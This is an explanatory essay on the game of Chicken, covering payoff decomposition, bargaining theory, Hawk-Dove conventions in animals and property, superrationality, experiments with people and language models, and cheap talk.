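Reaching the compromise is more like escaping the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the drivers agree to swerve, a driver who trusts the other to keep the agreement gains 1 by breaking it. They therefore need a way to enforce the agreement, or enough doubt about each other to make Straight look too risky. In the running example, if each driver thinks the other has a 60% chance of swerving, Swerve has an expected payoff of 4.4 and Straight 4.2. Both then swerve and reach the compromise without settling who should yield.

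These achievements can also move in opposite directions. With the crash payoff at −100, drivers in the mixed equilibrium avoid the crash more than 99.99% of the time and reach the compromise about 98% of the time, but exactly one of them yields in fewer than 2% of plays. Counting only the pure equilibria as successful coordination would therefore suggest that the drivers had become much worse at coordinating, even though they had become much safer.

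### A shared part and a rival part

Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, offer a more exact way to separate what two players have in common from what divides them. They split a game into two simpler games with the same actions. In the shared part, both players get the average of their original payoffs. In the rival part, each gets half the difference between them, so one player's gain is the other's loss. If an outcome gives Driver 1 a payoff of a and Driver 2 a payoff of b, the parts are

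- shared: (a + b)/2 for each driver
- rival: (a − b)/2 for Driver 1 and (b − a)/2 for Driver 2

Adding the parts gives back a and b. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011) points out that this is the only way to write a game as the sum of one with identical payoffs and one with exactly opposed payoffs. The running example splits as follows.

| Outcome | Original payoffs | Shared part | Rival part |
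|---|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |
| Only Driver 1 swerves | 2, 7 | 4.5, 4.5 | −2.5, 2.5 |
| Only Driver 2 swerves | 7, 2 | 4.5, 4.5 | 2.5, −2.5 |
| Both go Straight | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Whatever the other driver does, Swerve is better in the shared part of the payoffs (6 against 4.5, or 4.5 against 0), and Straight is better in the rival part (2.5 against 0, or 0 against −2.5). With these numbers, two drivers who cared only about their joint result would both swerve without having to predict each other, so they would have nothing to coordinate.

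The split also shows why each driver wants to do the opposite of the other. By going Straight, a driver always gains 2.5 in the rival part, but loses 1.5 in the shared part if the other driver swerves and 4.5 if the other goes Straight. Overall, the driver gains 1 if the other swerves and loses 2 if the other goes Straight, the same differences as in the original table.

The Prisoner's Dilemma above has the same rival part as Chicken. Its shared part differs only in the last row, where both drivers get 3 instead of 0. Whatever the other driver does, going Straight now lowers a driver's shared payoff by 1.5 and raises their rival payoff by 2.5, so it is the better choice.

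Battle of the Sexes has the same stakes in its rival part, but its shared part gives each friend 4.5 if they meet and 0 if they don't, which makes that part a pure coordination game. Two friends who cared only about their joint result would still need to find out which concert to attend, whereas two such drivers could both swerve. On this measure, Battle of the Sexes combines a conflict with a coordination problem, while the running example has only the conflict.

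#### When a common aim requires different actions

Other games of Chicken do contain a coordination problem. In the shared part, each driver gets C if both swerve, (W + Y)/2 if only one does, and X if neither does. Because W and Y are both greater than X, a driver maximizing this shared payoff should swerve if the other goes Straight. If the other swerves, the driver should also swerve when C is greater than (W + Y)/2, but go Straight when it is smaller. In the latter case, the drivers must take different actions to get the highest shared payoff.

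If W rises from 7 to 12, the payoffs still satisfy W > C > Y > X, so the game is still Chicken, but the shared part now gives each driver 7 if only one swerves and 6 if both do. Partners would want exactly one of them to go Straight and would need some way to decide which. If they had none and both randomised in the same way, their best strategy would be to swerve seven times in eight, for an average of 6.125 each. That is only 0.125 more than they would get by always swerving, so most of the possible gain of 1 depends on having a way to tell the partners apart.

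Dividing a fixed sum is the borderline case, where W + Y equals 2C. In the bargaining game with demands of 60 and 40, both equal 100, since the players divide the full sum either way. The shared part pays each player 50 in every outcome except breakdown. Players who pooled their winnings would only need to avoid breakdown, and either could do so by demanding 40.

Kalai and Kalai developed the split to work out what an arbitrator should recommend. Their arbitrator picks the outcome with the highest shared payoff and has one player compensate the other, according to how strong each would be in the rival part. In the 2011 working paper of the same title, they give the example of two hot-dog sellers who each choose between an airport, where they can sell 40 hot dogs, and a beach, where they can sell 100. If both sellers choose the same place, they divide its customers. One seller earns $1 per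 hot dog and the other earns $2.

Left to themselves, both sellers go to the beach and make $50 and $100. Together they would make the most if the $1 seller went to the airport and the $2 seller had the beach alone, for a total of $240. The arbitrator would recommend this and have the beach seller pay the other $55, leaving the beach seller with $145 and the airport seller with $95. In Chicken, neither driver is stronger in the rival part, so the same method gives them equal amounts. With W at 12, the driver who went Straight would pay the other 5, and each would end up with 7.

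These recommendations assume that players can pay each other and that a dollar is worth the same to both, but Chicken itself requires neither assumption. Multiplying all of Driver 2's payoffs by 10 would not change either driver's best responses, but it would change the split. The shared payoff would be 33 if both swerved and 36 if only Driver 1 did, so maximizing it would now require Driver 2 to go Straight. We can therefore say that the drivers have nothing to coordinate only if we measure their payoffs on the same scale, which is easy for hot-dog sellers but much harder for two governments facing a nuclear war.

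### What theorists have called the game

Schelling used the term "coordination game" only for games in which the players have identical preferences. He called a game "mixed-motive", or a bargaining game, if the players rank at least one pair of outcomes the same way and at least one pair in opposite ways. Chicken is a mixed-motive game because both drivers prefer the compromise to the crash but disagree about which of them should yield.

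Schelling's category is very broad, however. It includes Battle of the Sexes, the Prisoner's Dilemma, and even the Stag Hunt, since each hunter would rather be the one with the hare than the one waiting alone for the stag. He illustrated bargaining with a game closer to Battle of the Sexes than to Chicken. In it, Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty are on separate trains and both win a prize if they get off at the same station, but each prefers a different station.

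Political scientists took up Chicken as a model of conflict between states. In *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, O'Neill (1990) dates the payoff table to Rapoport's work in 1965, which is later than people often suppose, and notes that Ellsberg calculated no equilibria in his 1961 analysis of deterrence. By this account, Ellsberg played a smaller part in the game's history than Simpson claims.

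In 1971 the political scientist Glenn Snyder published an article on the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken as models of international politics. Zagare (2018) writes in *The Deterrence Project* that the article began as the first working paper of a research centre on negotiation and bargaining that Snyder directed at the University at Buffalo. In 1977 Snyder and his colleague Paul Diesing published a book that tested theories of crisis bargaining against sixteen case studies. They argued that states bargain differently in different crises because they are playing different two-by-two games. O'Neill mentions that John Conybeare applied the same approach to trade wars, sorting them into Prisoner's Dilemmas and games of Chicken.

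Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, doubts that analysts should sort disputes by the game they resemble. Choosing the right game requires knowing how each state ranks the outcomes, and Fearon thinks this is so difficult partly because the games are poor models of what leaders face. There are nearly always many possible treaties on arms or trade, so states first have to bargain over which one to adopt and then have to enforce it. Most disputes therefore involve both a bargaining problem, which resembles Chicken or Battle of the Sexes, and an enforcement problem, which resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma.

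Fearon also describes a disagreement over how to classify Chicken. Most game theorists see it as coordination between players with conflicting interests, but the political scientist Stephen Krasner grouped it with the Prisoner's Dilemma as a case of "market failure". Krasner's grouping makes sense if the drivers are trying to reach the compromise, because they face the same temptation to cheat as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If they are trying to settle who yields, the game theorists' view makes sense, because neither driver has a reason to break that settlement.

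The difference matters because a remedy for one problem can make the other worse. States that expect to deal with each other for a long time have more reason to keep an agreement, since they would lose future cooperation by cheating. But Fearon shows that they also have more reason to hold out for better terms, because they will live with those terms for longer.

### Collective action problems and bargaining problems

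Fearon, drawing on Nash and Schelling, defines a bargaining problem as a situation with several self-enforcing agreements that all the parties prefer to no agreement but rank differently. Chicken meets this definition if "no agreement" means the crash, since even the driver who yields gets 2 instead of 0. It doesn't if "no agreement" means the mixed equilibrium, in which each driver's expected payoff is 4.67, because the driver who yields would then do better without the agreement. Whether Chicken is a bargaining problem therefore depends on what we assume the players expect to happen if they don't settle.

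DiGiovanni distinguishes bargaining problems from collective action problems. In a collective action problem, the parties agree on an efficient outcome they all want, but something stops them from reaching it. The usual examples are the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. In a bargaining problem, the parties may insist on different efficient outcomes. DiGiovanni's examples are Chicken and the ultimatum game.

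The same remedy affects the two kinds of problem differently. Suppose Driver 1 can make a binding promise to swerve if and only if Driver 2 does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this removes the temptation to cheat, because Driver 2 now gets 6 for swerving and only 3 for going Straight, and so swerves. If Driver 2 went Straight anyway, Driver 1 would lose nothing by keeping the promise and going Straight too, since Driver 1 gets 3 that way and 2 by swerving.

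The same promise in Chicken gives Driver 2 a choice between a payoff of 6 and a crash, so it works if Driver 2 believes it and is still free to respond. But if Driver 2 goes Straight, keeping the promise means a crash for Driver 1, who could have had 2 by yielding. Driver 2 may go Straight because they expect Driver 1 to back down, or because they have already made a binding promise to go Straight whatever happens. The two drivers' promises can therefore cause a crash together, even if each would lead to a good outcome if the other driver accepted it.

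Chicken is partly a collective action problem. In the running example, both drivers prefer the compromise to the mixed equilibrium, but they disagree once either driver thinks they can get a payoff of 7. DiGiovanni argues that more capable parties should get better at solving the problems they agree about, but that greater capability doesn't obviously guarantee a solution when each wants a different outcome.

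## Can players avoid the crash without any communication?

Two drivers who can't communicate avoid a crash if at least one swerves, but each wants the other to do it. In the mixed equilibrium of the running example, exactly one driver swerves in only 4/9 of plays. Drivers who meet at a narrow bridge usually do much better than that without talking, so they must be relying on something outside the payoff table.

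### Focal points

Part of that help comes from focal points, like the $50 that most people chose when Schelling asked them to claim a share of $100. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he also asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City with no prior agreement and no way to get in touch. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The booth is no better than many other meeting places, but people choose it because they expect the other person to think of it too. When Schelling asked 42 people to name heads or tails and try to match a partner, 36 chose heads.

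A focal point can help even when the players want different things. In another of Schelling's questions, a Battle of the Sexes, player A gets $3 and player B gets $2 if both say heads, the prizes are reversed if both say tails, and neither gets anything if their answers differ. Sixteen of the 22 people in role A said heads, and so did 15 of the 22 in role B, although heads gave B the smaller prize. If we paired these people at random, they would match about 58% of the time, compared with 48% in the mixed equilibrium. But *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) found that even a small difference between the players' payoffs could greatly weaken the effect of an obvious label.

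Chicken is harder than matching heads or tails because the players need to do different things. Both players can follow the rule "say heads", but in Chicken one driver has to swerve while the other goes Straight. The game is symmetric, so any reason for Driver 1 to swerve is equally a reason for Driver 2. If Straight stands out as the sensible action, both drivers go Straight and crash. If Swerve stands out, both swerve, and each then has a reason to go Straight instead.

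Renaming the actions "1 first" and "2 first" turns Chicken into a game of matching. The obvious focal point is "1 first", but it only helps if the drivers know which of them is Driver 1. Whoever drew up the payoff table assigned those numbers, and nothing about two approaching cars shows which driver is which.

### Who arrived first

Suppose the drivers meet at a one-lane bridge and both can see who arrived first. The payoffs are unchanged, but the drivers can now follow the rule that whoever arrives first goes first. If both follow it, they are in one of the two pure equilibria, so they never crash and neither gains by breaking the rule. Biologists call a difference like arrival order an uncorrelated asymmetry because it doesn't affect the payoffs.

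The difference has to be visible to both drivers. If each believes they arrived first, both go Straight. They also have to apply the same rule to it, since "the later driver goes first" would work just as well as "first come, first served". A driver who follows "first come, first served" can crash into one who follows "give way to the right", even if both see the situation clearly.

Such a rule can also be worse for the drivers than having no rule. In the running example, a driver who is equally likely to arrive first or second gets 4.5 on average, while the mixed equilibrium gives 4.67. The rule prevents crashes, but it also prevents both drivers from swerving, the outcome with the highest total payoff. With the crash payoff at −100, the rule still gives 4.5, while the mixed equilibrium gives 5.96. The rule does much better when winning is worth more. If only W changes, to 10, the rule gives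 each driver 6 on average, compared with 3.33 in the mixed equilibrium.

### Hawk-Dove and the owner's advantage

Biologists have studied these rules most closely, because animals have to settle disputes without making agreements. John Maynard Smith and George Price asked in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973) why animals of the same species so seldom fight to the death. They simulated contests between five strategies, which Maynard Smith later reduced to the two in the Hawk-Dove game.

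Two animals compete for something worth V. A Hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt. A Dove makes a display but retreats if the other attacks. Biologists usually write the cost of injury as C, but calling it K avoids confusion with the payoff for compromise. Two Hawks are equally likely to win V or to lose K, so each gets (V − K)/2 on average. Two Doves get V/2 each, and a Hawk that meets a Dove takes all of V. In the terms used for the drivers,

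- W = V
- C = V/2
- Y = 0
- X = (V − K)/2

This game is Chicken when the harm from an injury, K, is greater than the value of the prize, V, and a Prisoner's Dilemma when K is less than V. With V = 4 and K = 10, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Animal 2: Dove | Animal 2: Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Animal 1: Dove** | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| **Animal 1: Hawk** | 4, 0 | −3, −3 |

In the mixed equilibrium, each animal plays Hawk with probability V/K, or 40%. They fight in 16% of encounters, and each gets 1.2 on average.

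Animals don't need to work any of this out, because the payoffs stand for offspring, so strategies that do well become more common. Maynard Smith and Price called a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once almost the whole population uses it, a rare animal that does something else leaves fewer offspring. When the animals cannot tell their roles apart, the mixture of 40% Hawk and 60% Dove is evolutionarily stable.

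Now suppose one animal already holds the territory and the other is an intruder, and each animal is the owner half the time. The next table shows how well a rare strategy does in a population where owners fight and intruders retreat.

| The rare animal's strategy | Payoff as owner | Payoff as intruder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight as owner, retreat as intruder | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Always Hawk | 4 | −3 | 0.5 |
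| Always Dove | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Retreat as owner, fight as intruder | 2 | −3 | −0.5 |

The rule in the first row, which everyone else follows, has the highest average payoff, so it is stable. Biologists call it the Bourgeois strategy. It also gives each animal more than the 1.2 it would get in the mixed equilibrium, because nobody gets hurt.

The opposite rule, under which owners retreat and intruders fight, is stable for the same reason. An animal that follows it gets 0 as owner and 4 as intruder, again an average of 2. An owner that defends its territory anyway meets an intruder that is ready to fight, and gets −3 instead of 0. The payoffs therefore cannot explain why one rule is so much more familiar than the other. The reason may be that, under the opposite rule, an intruder that wins a territory becomes its owner and has to give it up to the next intruder, so no animal keeps a territory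 long enough to benefit from it.

The opposite rule may nevertheless exist. In the 1970s J. Wesley Burgess described a Mexican spider, *Oecobius civitas*, that lives in crowded groups. When a spider driven from its shelter enters another spider's shelter, the occupant often darts out to look for a new one instead of fighting, and may then displace a third spider.

The best-known evidence for the usual rule comes from Nick Davies's *Territorial Defence in the Speckled Wood Butterfly* (1978). Male butterflies in a wood near Oxford occupied patches of sunlight, where they waited for females. When another male arrived, the two spiralled upwards for a few seconds and the intruder left. Davies removed some owners, let other males settle in their patches and then released the original owners, who now lost. When he got two males to settle in the same patch without noticing each other, both behaved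 like the owner, and their contests lasted about ten times as long. We would expect this if the butterflies followed the rule and disagreed about who owned the patch.

But ownership may be correlated with a trait that affects the contest, in which case it isn't an arbitrary difference between the two animals. Darrell Kemp and Christer Wiklund (2004), in *Residency Effects in Animal Contests*, studied the same species and argued that owners win because more aggressive males are more likely to become owners.

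Experiments that swap the roles of the same two animals are better at ruling out the possibility that owners win just because they are stronger. In the 1970s Hans Kummer and colleagues put a male hamadryas baboon with an unfamiliar female while a second male watched. When they let the second male in, he did not challenge the first. When they reversed the roles, the male who had been the owner held back. Strength alone cannot explain both results. But later work found that a stronger rival was more willing to challenge when the female showed little preference for her partner. Owners in nature usually win, but only a few studies suggest that they win because they are owners.

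### Property as a convention

The economist Robert Sugden (1986), in *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare*, argued that human property could have begun in the same way. People who repeatedly compete for the same things are playing Hawk-Dove, and they don't need a government to tell them who should give way. Once enough of them give way to whoever has possession, everyone else does better by doing the same.

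In *Spontaneous Order* (1989), Sugden described how people in a Yorkshire fishing village collected driftwood after a storm. Whoever first reached a stretch of shore after high tide could gather the wood there into piles, and two stones on top marked a pile as taken. If the owner had not removed it after two more high tides, anyone could take it. Latecomers respected the stones, though no law required it, because they expected the owner to defend the pile, and the owner defended it because latecomers usually backed down.

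Sugden thought that people favour possession because it can settle almost any dispute and it is usually easy to see who has something, not because it is fair. A rule like "whoever needs it more" gives both sides room to argue, and they fight if each believes they have the stronger case. A simple rule is therefore more likely to spread, even if it rewards people for little more than arriving first.

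Even people the rule disadvantages have a reason to follow it. Someone who always reaches the beach late would prefer another convention, but gains nothing by following it alone. Sugden argued that such rules also acquire moral force, because people who follow them come to resent anyone who doesn't. This would help keep the rule in place when people are tempted to break it.

Sugden's account is better at explaining why a convention lasts than how strangers find one. The villagers already knew what two stones meant. People without that history could disagree about whether the same pile belonged to the first person to see it, the first to touch it or the one who did the most work.

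### Players who reason alike

Suppose two drivers have nothing to tell them apart, and each knows that the other reasons in exactly the same way. Whatever one concludes, the other will conclude too, so they can rule out the outcomes in which only one swerves. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality in *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery* (1983).

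In the running example, the two drivers then choose between both swerving, for 6 each, and both going Straight, for 0, so they swerve. Neither is tempted to go Straight for 7 instead of 6, because a driver who does so must expect the other to do the same.

They could also both decide to randomise. If each swerves with probability q, and they make their random choices independently, each can expect

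q²C + q(1 − q)(W + Y) + (1 − q)²X

If both drivers swerve with probability q, each has an expected payoff of 9q − 3q² in the running example. This is highest when q is 1, so always swerving is best. More generally, if both go from always swerving to swerving slightly less often, the main effect is to replace some outcomes worth 2C in total with outcomes worth W + Y. When W + Y is greater than 2C, this raises their expected payoff, so superrational drivers have to randomise. With W = 12, they should swerve seven times in eight, just as partners with no way to tell each other apart would. Each then expects far more than the 3 from that game's ordinary mixed equilibrium, but they will sometimes crash.

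This argument is controversial because one driver's choice doesn't cause the other's. If Driver 1 is confident that Driver 2 has chosen to swerve, Driver 1 gets more by going Straight. Defenders of superrationality reply that Driver 1 cannot reasonably be confident that Driver 2 will swerve while planning to go Straight, because Driver 1's own plan is evidence of what Driver 2 has decided.

If we accept this reply, the drivers don't have to be certain that they think alike. Suppose Driver 1 believes there is a probability s that Driver 2 will make the same choice, and that otherwise Driver 2 will certainly swerve. Swerving gives Driver 1 a payoff of 6 either way. Going Straight gives an expected payoff of 7(1 − s), so swerving is better whenever s is more than 1/7. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a crash payoff of 3, the threshold is 1/4. Superrationality requires less similarity in Chicken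 because a crash gives each driver 0 instead of 3.

However, a driver who wrongly assumes that the other reasons the same way can do badly. If Driver 1 swerves on superrational grounds and Driver 2 predicts this by ordinary reasoning, Driver 2 goes Straight and gets 7, while Driver 1 gets 2. It isn't enough for both to be intelligent, or even for both to know the argument. Hofstadter offered 20 friends a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each made one choice that applied to all the others. He had hoped they would see that they were all in the same position and cooperate, but 14 of them defected.

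### Experiments with people

Rapoport and Chammah's 1966 study, *The Game of Chicken*, was an early test of how people play. Pairs of students played the same game hundreds of times without talking. The experimenters varied how bad the crash was, and players swerved more often when it was worse. The mixed equilibrium predicts this, but simple caution would also explain it.

Silent players can also influence each other when the game is repeated. Going Straight several times in a row is a kind of message, and a pair can take turns at winning. In the running example, taking turns gives each player an average of 4.5 a round, while always swerving gives each 6. A player who breaks a pattern of mutual swerving gains 1 in that round but may face retaliation in the next, so we can't infer from a high rate of swerving in a repeated game what people would do in a single encounter.

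*A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2013) cites an experiment that compared repeated Chicken with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The Chicken payoffs were 300 for winning, 200 for both swerving, 100 for swerving alone and 0 for the crash. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player got 400 for defecting against a cooperator, 300 if both cooperated, 0 if both defected and −100 for cooperating alone. The four payoffs averaged 150 in both games, but people cooperated significantly more in Chicken.

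*Narcissistic and dependent traits and behavior in four archetypal 2-person, 2-choice games* reports that 69 of 98 people (70%) cooperated in Chicken, meaning they swerved, without communication. If they chose independently and we paired them at random, both players would swerve in about 50% of pairs, only one would swerve in 42%, and they would crash in 9%. In the same study, 78% cooperated in a Prisoner's Dilemma presented as an exchange of closed bags. People don't always cooperate more in Chicken than in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the story and the payoffs probably both affect how often they cooperate.

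None of these results shows that people can sort themselves into winners and losers. Ryan Oprea, Keith Henwood and Daniel Friedman (2011) tested this more directly in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*. Their players could switch between Hawk and Dove at any moment during a two-minute period, and earned money continuously. When everyone belonged to a single population, play came close to the symmetric mixed equilibrium. When the same people were divided into two populations and faced only members of the other one, play moved towards an equilibrium in which one population mostly played Hawk and the other mostly played Dove. The division gave the players roles without changing the payoffs. Unlike two drivers who meet once, the players also had time to see how the other population was behaving.

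### Experiments with language models

Copies of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, reason more alike than any two people do. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of each of 13 models play one another once, without communicating. They showed each copy the payoff table, told it that the other player was running the same model, and asked it to maximise its own reward. Each copy answered with a probability for each action.

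The researchers scored only the players' joint payoff. A score of 1 is the best possible joint payoff, −1 is the worst, and 0 means the copies did as well as in the worst symmetric equilibrium, which in Chicken is the mixed-strategy equilibrium. In Chicken, the 11 models with downloadable weights scored between −0.21 and 0.76, and most were close to 0. The two larger commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, had strongly positive scores.

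A high score might mean that the copies took different roles or that both of them yielded. Sinishaw and colleagues don't report how often each happened, but the scoring rule gives some indication. In the running example, two copies that both swerve have a joint payoff of 12 and score 1. If only one swerves, their joint payoff is 9, just below the 9.33 of the mixed equilibrium, and they score about −0.04. Copies that avoided every crash by taking different roles would therefore seem to have achieved nothing. If W is 12 instead of 7, different roles score 1 and mutual swerving scores 0.75. What a high score means therefore depends on whether W + Y is greater than 2C.

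The anti-coordination games in the same study are more revealing, because both players gain by choosing different actions. Gemma 3 12B had the highest Chicken score of the downloadable models, at 0.76, but it and two other Gemma models scored below −0.5 in anti-coordination. Copies of Gemma 3 12B evidently tended to make the same choice, so its high score in Chicken probably came from both copies yielding, as superrational players would.

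GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in both kinds of game, so its copies could take different roles. Two copies with identical instructions and separate random choices couldn't do this reliably. In a two-action game where both players get the same payoff for differing, they would differ at most half the time, for a score of 0. Something must have distinguished the copies. The researchers probably queried them as Player 1 and Player 2, which would give them the numbers that the two approaching cars lack. But the researchers state in their discussion that the copies had no player number to break the tie, so it is hard to be sure what the successful models used.

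*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses stories instead of payoff tables. Its 1,535 high-stakes scenarios include 379 games of Chicken. In each scenario, a model reads the situation from one side's point of view and recommends an action, then separately does the same for the other side. Across 15 models, both sides yielded in 77% of the Chicken scenarios and exactly one yielded in 13%. The remaining 10% were crashes or unusable answers.

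The average hides large differences between the models.

| Model | Both yield | Exactly one yields |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 97% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79% | 17% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 40% | 39% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27% | 31% |

The models that did best hardly ever took different roles. They had little reason to, since mutual yielding gave the highest total payoff, or tied for it, in 94% of the Chicken scenarios. The benchmark therefore can't show whether they would take different roles when the best outcome required it.

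Caution seems to explain the results better than goodwill. When Cobben and colleagues showed the models only the payoffs, without the stories, the share of games with the best total outcome fell by an average of 47 percentage points in the Prisoner's Dilemma but rose by 2 in Chicken. Concern about preventing catastrophe also appeared more often in the models' reasoning about Chicken than about any other game. A model that swerves because a crash would be terrible doesn't need to trust the other player or assume they both reason the same way.

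Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, found a similar pattern in repeated games, where the models could see earlier rounds. Most of the 25 models were unwilling to risk a crash, even though they differed greatly in how cooperative they were. Cooperation rates in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%, but 20 of the models scored below 0.09 on an index of risk-taking based on how often they chose the risky option in two versions of Chicken.

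### Taking advantage of an agent that yields

An agent that always swerves will never crash. But anyone who knows this can go Straight and get 7 every time, leaving the agent with 2. In a single encounter, the agent has no better reply to Straight than swerving, but it does badly over time because others know it will swerve.

Suppose that everyone in a large population always swerves and gets 6. A newcomer who goes Straight gets 7, so others have a reason to do the same. Going Straight remains the better choice until a third of the population does it. By then everyone expects 4.67, so even the first players to go Straight are worse off than when everyone swerved.

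The more reliably a player swerves, the more tempting it is to exploit them. If people swerved 70% of the time in the running example, an opponent would expect about 4.9 from going Straight and 4.8 from swerving. Both sides yielded in 97% of scenarios with Claude 4.5 Opus, so each side yielded at least that often. Against a player that swerves 97% of the time, an opponent would expect about 6.8 from going Straight and 5.9 from swerving. A potential exploiter can learn from a published benchmark which kind of opponent it is facing.

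Cobben and colleagues also combined the models' existing answers to calculate what would happen if different models played each other. In Chicken, pairing Claude 4.5 Opus with other models instead of itself lowered the share of scenarios with the best total payoff by 8 percentage points. For Qwen3 8B, the share rose by 19 points because more cautious partners prevented crashes. These totals don't show how the payoff was divided. When only one side yields in the running example, the joint payoff of 9 consists of 2 for the player who yields and 7 for the other.

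The models in these pairings did not know whom they were facing, so none was deliberately exploiting another. But elsewhere in the study, models often went Straight after being told the other side would swerve. The same model can therefore look cooperative when it is unsure about its opponent and take advantage of one it expects to swerve.

An agent could protect itself by swerving less predictably. If it swerves 60% of the time, an opponent who knows this does slightly better by swerving than by going straight. When the opponent swerves, the agent gets 6.4 on average, more than it would get from mutual swerving. But if both players adopt this policy and neither adjusts to the other, they crash in 16% of encounters and each gets only 4.32 on average.

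## Does talking, or a shared signal, settle who yields?

Drivers who can't communicate run some risk of a crash unless something distinguishes them, such as who arrived first. If they could talk, they might agree on who gives way. Economists call messages that are free to send and bind nobody cheap talk. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) reject two common views of it: that nobody should believe such messages, and that they reliably lead to an efficient outcome. In one example, Susan and Roberto want to eat together and don't mind which of three good restaurants they choose. Susan says where she is going, and Roberto believes her because she would gain nothing by misleading him, whereas each driver in Chicken could gain a great deal by misleading the other.

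### Announcing a choice

Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, asked whether talk could help firms considering entering a market with room for only one. The same method applies to the two drivers. Suppose both announce Swerve or Straight at the same moment, before they choose, and share a convention about what the announcements mean. If the announcements differ, both drivers do as they said. If the announcements match, they ignore them and play the mixed equilibrium, which is worth 14/3, or about 4.67, to each. Driver 1 can then expect the following payoffs.

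| | Driver 2 announces Swerve | Driver 2 announces Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 announces Swerve** | 4.67 | 2 |
| **Driver 1 announces Straight** | 7 | 4.67 |

Driver 1 does better by announcing Straight, whatever Driver 2 announces. If Driver 2 announces Straight, Driver 1 gets 4.67 by also announcing Straight, but only 2 by announcing Swerve and yielding. Both drivers therefore announce Straight and then play as they would have without talking, with the same one in nine chance of a crash.

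The same convention does help the two friends in Battle of the Sexes. Their mixed equilibrium gives each only 1.56, so a friend who expects the other to insist does better by conceding and getting 2. In the symmetric equilibrium of the talking stage, each friend insists with probability 49/53, or about 92%. They agree in about 14% of conversations and otherwise fall back on the mixed equilibrium. Talking raises their chance of meeting from 35% to 44% and their expected payoff from 1.56 to 1.97. This fits Farrell's general finding that talk helps such players coordinate, but never completely if their interests conflict at all.

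Further rounds of talk add little. Farrell and Rabin cite a proof by Rabin that, with enough rounds, each player should get at least what they would get in the other's favourite equilibrium, since at worst they can give up and say "You choose." This guarantees each friend a payoff of 2, slightly more than one round gives them. It also guarantees each driver 2, but a driver can get that without talking, by swerving.

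Farrell's firms are more like the friends than the drivers. Rasmusen (2001), in *Notes on Item 30*, points out that the result depends on the "crucial" assumption that a firm that stays out does better if the other enters than if both stay out. Rasmusen finds this unusual, since we would normally expect a firm outside the market to get the same either way. In Chicken the opposite is true, because a driver who swerves does better if the other swerves too.

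### How much depends on the convention

The drivers could instead use their messages to toss a coin, in a way Farrell and Rabin describe. Each says "odd" or "even" at the same moment. If they say the same word, Driver 1 goes Straight, and if they say different words, Driver 2 does. As long as one driver picks a word at random, the other can't influence the result. If both drivers follow this convention, talking settles who yields every time. But Farrell and Rabin doubt that people usually talk this way. They expect each side to argue for the outcome it prefers.

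If only Driver 1 can speak and Driver 2 believes what he hears, Driver 1 announces Straight and gets 7. The drivers might also ignore everything they hear. This "babbling" equilibrium always exists, because a speaker who will be ignored may as well choose words at random, and random words give the listener no reason to pay attention.

None of these conventions can raise the drivers' joint payoff above what they get in silence. When both players hear and understand every message, they still have to play some Nash equilibrium once the talking stops. Open talk can therefore only mix the outcomes of the game's Nash equilibria, a well-known result that Blume (2025) takes as his starting point in *Correlation through Language Games*. In the running example, the joint payoff is 9 in each of the two pure equilibria and 9.33 in the mixed one, so the drivers can't get more than 9.33 between them however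 long they talk. They can't reach the compromise, worth 12, by talking, because each would go Straight after hearing the other promise to swerve.

### Promises that carry no information

Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for whether to believe what someone says about their own plans. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only when it is true. If two friends want to go to the same concert, "I'm going to the Bach concert" passes both tests. It is self-signalling because a speaker who planned to hear Stravinsky would not want to send the other friend to Bach.

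In Chicken, "I'm going Straight" is self-committing, because a listener who believes it will swerve, which makes going straight the speaker's best move. But it isn't self-signalling, because a driver who secretly plans to swerve also wants to be believed, and gets 6 instead of 2 if the other driver swerves. "I'm going to swerve" is self-committing too, but a driver who means it would rather not be believed. The listener therefore has reason to doubt both messages.

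Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that even a promise to do what both sides want may carry no information. His example, as Farrell and Rabin retell it, is a version of the Stag Hunt in which each hunter gets 9 if both hunt the stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8, because nobody else is after the rabbits. A hunter who plans to catch rabbits still wants the other to hunt the stag, because that means getting 8 instead of 7. Each hunter therefore has a reason to promise to hunt the stag, whatever they intend to do, so the listener learns nothing from the promise.

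Farrell and Rabin accept the logic of Aumann's objection but suspect talk would help the hunters anyway. Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, say the experimental evidence then available seemed to favour Farrell's view that a message only has to be self-committing. They also show that Aumann's objection can be decisive when one side is unsure about the other's circumstances.

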